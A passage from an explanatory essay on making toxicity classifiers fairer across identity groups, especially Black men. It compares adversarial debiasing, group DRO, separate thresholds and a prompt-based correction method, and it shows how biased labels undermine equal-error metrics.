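A gradient here is the direction in which a classifier's error grows fastest. Training therefore adjusts the shared part to improve toxicity predictions and worsen identity predictions, and λ sets the weight given to the second aim.

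The adversarial models had an F1 of 0.63 or 0.64, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.64. The cruder method of deleting 751 words associated with identities reduced F1 to 0.55. When Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments mentioning religion from the training data and tested the models on such comments, the ordinary model scored 0.57 and the best adversarial model scored 0.59. They trained each model only once, so a difference of 0.02 could be due to chance.

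It is also doubtful that the method removed much identity information from the models. The version that Schäfer and colleagues use for their examples still predicted specific identities slightly better than the ordinary model (F1 of 0.08 against 0.07), because they had also trained it to recognise whether a comment mentions any identity. Their main results don't include FPRs or combined identities. The approach could handle combinations only if annotators tagged comments about Black men as such.

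### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, is meant to protect the small groups that ordinary training neglects. It minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

choose the model that minimises max over g of (average loss on group g)

Loss is the measure of error used in training. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases it while the group's loss is high, and trains on the weighted examples.

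*WILDS* reports results for this method on its version of Civil Comments, which has 269,038 training comments. The score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest true positive or true negative rate on comments that mention any one of the benchmark's eight identities. None of the eight is a combined identity.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
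| Equal weight for toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, toxic and non-toxic | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO, toxicity label and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from giving toxic comments more weight, which requires no information about identity. The ordinary model missed many toxic comments because they are a minority of the data. Also accounting for whether a comment mentions Black people improved the result by less than a point, well within the variation between training runs. This helped slightly with comments about Black people but made the model less accurate on some others, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

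The error gaps between identities remained large. The third row of the table shows the error rates of the model trained without identity labels.

| Group mentioned | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Women | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Black people | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White people | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ people | 24.0% | 26.3% |

The researchers also trained a model with 512 groups, one for every combination of the toxicity label and the eight identity tags. Some of these groups contain comments tagged both Black and male. The model performed about as well as the other DRO models on the usual 16 groups, but *WILDS* reports no error rates for the combinations and says the data are too sparse to estimate them well.

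### Separate thresholds

A site could keep the same model but use a different threshold for each group. In the earlier example, the scores of harmless posts followed bell curves with averages of 0.30 for white women and 0.38 for Black men, and a threshold of 0.5 gave FPRs of 2.3% and 11.5%. Raising the threshold for Black men to 0.58 would lower their FPR to 2.3% as well.

Raising the threshold for Black men may make the classifier miss more of their toxic posts, depending on how it scores those posts. If it also scores them 0.08 too high, the higher threshold equalises the false negative rates (FNRs) too. But if toxic posts average 0.70 for both groups, with the same spread as harmless ones, the FNR for Black men rises from 2.3% to 11.5%. Equalising both types of error then requires more than adjusting the threshold. Morina and colleagues' method also randomises some decisions, which can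 mean deliberately making them less accurate for the group with lower error rates.

Group-specific thresholds suit small groups. Wang and colleagues note that methods of this kind learn only one or two numbers per group, so they are less likely to overfit than a full training run. With 300 harmless posts from a group, a developer can set a threshold for an FPR of 5% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

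Setting different thresholds for different groups is difficult because the site has to know the author's group for every post. Few sites ask users about their race, and comments can be anonymous. A site could infer race from dialect, but it would then apply one rule to Black men who write in AAE and another to those who write in SAE. Anyone could also imitate the dialect to get the more lenient threshold. The identity mentioned in a comment is easier to use, since *WILDS* describes it as relatively straightforward to predict from the text. A site would still need a rule for comments that mention several groups.

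Separate thresholds also raise legal problems. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cut-off scores by race on employment tests. That ban doesn't cover content moderation, but a separate threshold for Black men would also explicitly distinguish people by race, as well as by sex. European data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, so even inferring an author's race could require a special justification.

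Sending low-confidence classifications to human moderators doesn't require identity information, but it isn't necessarily fairer. *WILDS* cites work by Jones and colleagues showing that models that abstain on low-confidence posts can become even less accurate for minority groups on the posts they still classify.

### Correcting a language model through its prompt

Sites that use someone else's language model usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a method called FairToT for implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility indirectly:

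1. Replace the group named in a sentence with a placeholder, then fill it with each group on a list, as in "Immigrants should not be allowed to live here".
2. Prompt the model for the probability that each version is implicit hate, and calculate the variance across groups.
3. Combine this with a second figure, which shows how much the effect of naming each group varies from sentence to sentence:

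risk = 0.5 × min(variance across groups, 0.25) / 0.25 + 0.5 × average variance across sentences

4. If the risk is 0.35 or more, prompt the model again. The new prompt tells it to confirm that only the group differs, judge the meaning without regard to the group, and return probabilities no more than 0.02 apart.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a long-superseded model, this reduced the average variance on tweets from extremist accounts from about 0.11 to 0.0001 or less. But this shows only that the model followed its instructions, because the prompt dictates the result. It even includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the probabilities in turn, so that they aren't identical. Three otherwise equal numbers with those offsets have a variance of 0.000067, and 20 of the 21 results for GPT-3.5-Turbo lie between 0.000066 and 0.000074.

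Ren and colleagues tested only on implicit hate and didn't measure accuracy, so their result doesn't show that the scores were right. A model that gave every version of a sentence a toxicity probability of 0.1 would look perfectly fair while missing all the hate. They also included no harmless sentences, so they couldn't calculate a false positive rate.

The trigger also seems too lax. In the paper's own example of bias, the model gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for Black people, white people and immigrants, a variance of 0.006. With a second figure of 0.2, typical of the GPT-3.5-Turbo results, the risk is only 0.11, so the method would not correct the bias.

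Adding "Black men" and "Black women" to the list would be easy. A proper test would also include harmless sentences and report both error rates. The method can't help when a Black man's dialect raises the toxicity score of a post that names no group.

### Equal errors against biased labels

The main objection to most of these methods is that they treat the human labels as correct. Constraints, worst-group training and separate thresholds all equalise errors measured against those labels, so a model that reproduces biased labels exactly shows no error gap.

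A model can pass without copying the labels perfectly. Suppose that annotators wrongly marked 20% of Black men's harmless posts as toxic, but only 5% of everyone else's. Developers then train a classifier that flags 70% of the posts labelled toxic and 5% of those labelled harmless in every group. If it flags the mislabelled posts as often as the others labelled toxic, the true FPR is

Black men: 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 5% = 18%

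Everyone else: 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.3%

Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in their census experiment, where the group with the most positive labels still ranked first after fairness training. *WILDS* adds that equal error rates don't necessarily mean equal treatment, because some groups' comments may be harder to judge or have less reliable labels.

Fairness constraints can sometimes undo label bias. Diana and Tolbert build on work by Blum and Stangl, who studied when such constraints help a model recover from biased data. Their analysis assumes that the groups don't overlap and have the same true rate of positive examples. The four combinations of race and gender meet the first condition, but broader groups such as Black authors and men overlap.

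In the simplest case, the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to wording. The posts labelled harmless are then a fair sample of all harmless posts, so the measured FPR is the true one, and equalising it helps. But equalising the measured TPR would do harm. Suppose each group writes 100 toxic and 900 harmless posts, and an accurate classifier flags 70% of the toxic posts and 5% of the harmless ones. With the mislabelling rates above, 280 of Black men's posts are labelled toxic and the classifier flags 79 of them, so its measured TPR is 28%. For everyone else, the measured TPR is 50%. A constraint like the one Subramanian and colleagues used would therefore push the classifier to flag more of Black men's posts.

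Labelling mistakes in real corpora probably aren't random, because annotators seem to react to dialect and reclaimed slurs, and a classifier can learn that pattern. Equalising the measured false positive rate would then remove only part of the gap.

A better approach is to combine the methods. A developer could train on the large, flawed corpus, then have informed panels relabel a few hundred posts from each combined group and use only the relabeled posts to choose among models and set the threshold. The site would need no identity information to apply a single threshold to everyone. This approach wouldn't remove what the model learned from the bad labels, and panels may disagree about the posts that matter most. But the developer would at least be choosing models by their errors against better labels, and could check whether a gap had narrowed because the error rate for Black men fell or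 because the rate for everyone else rose.
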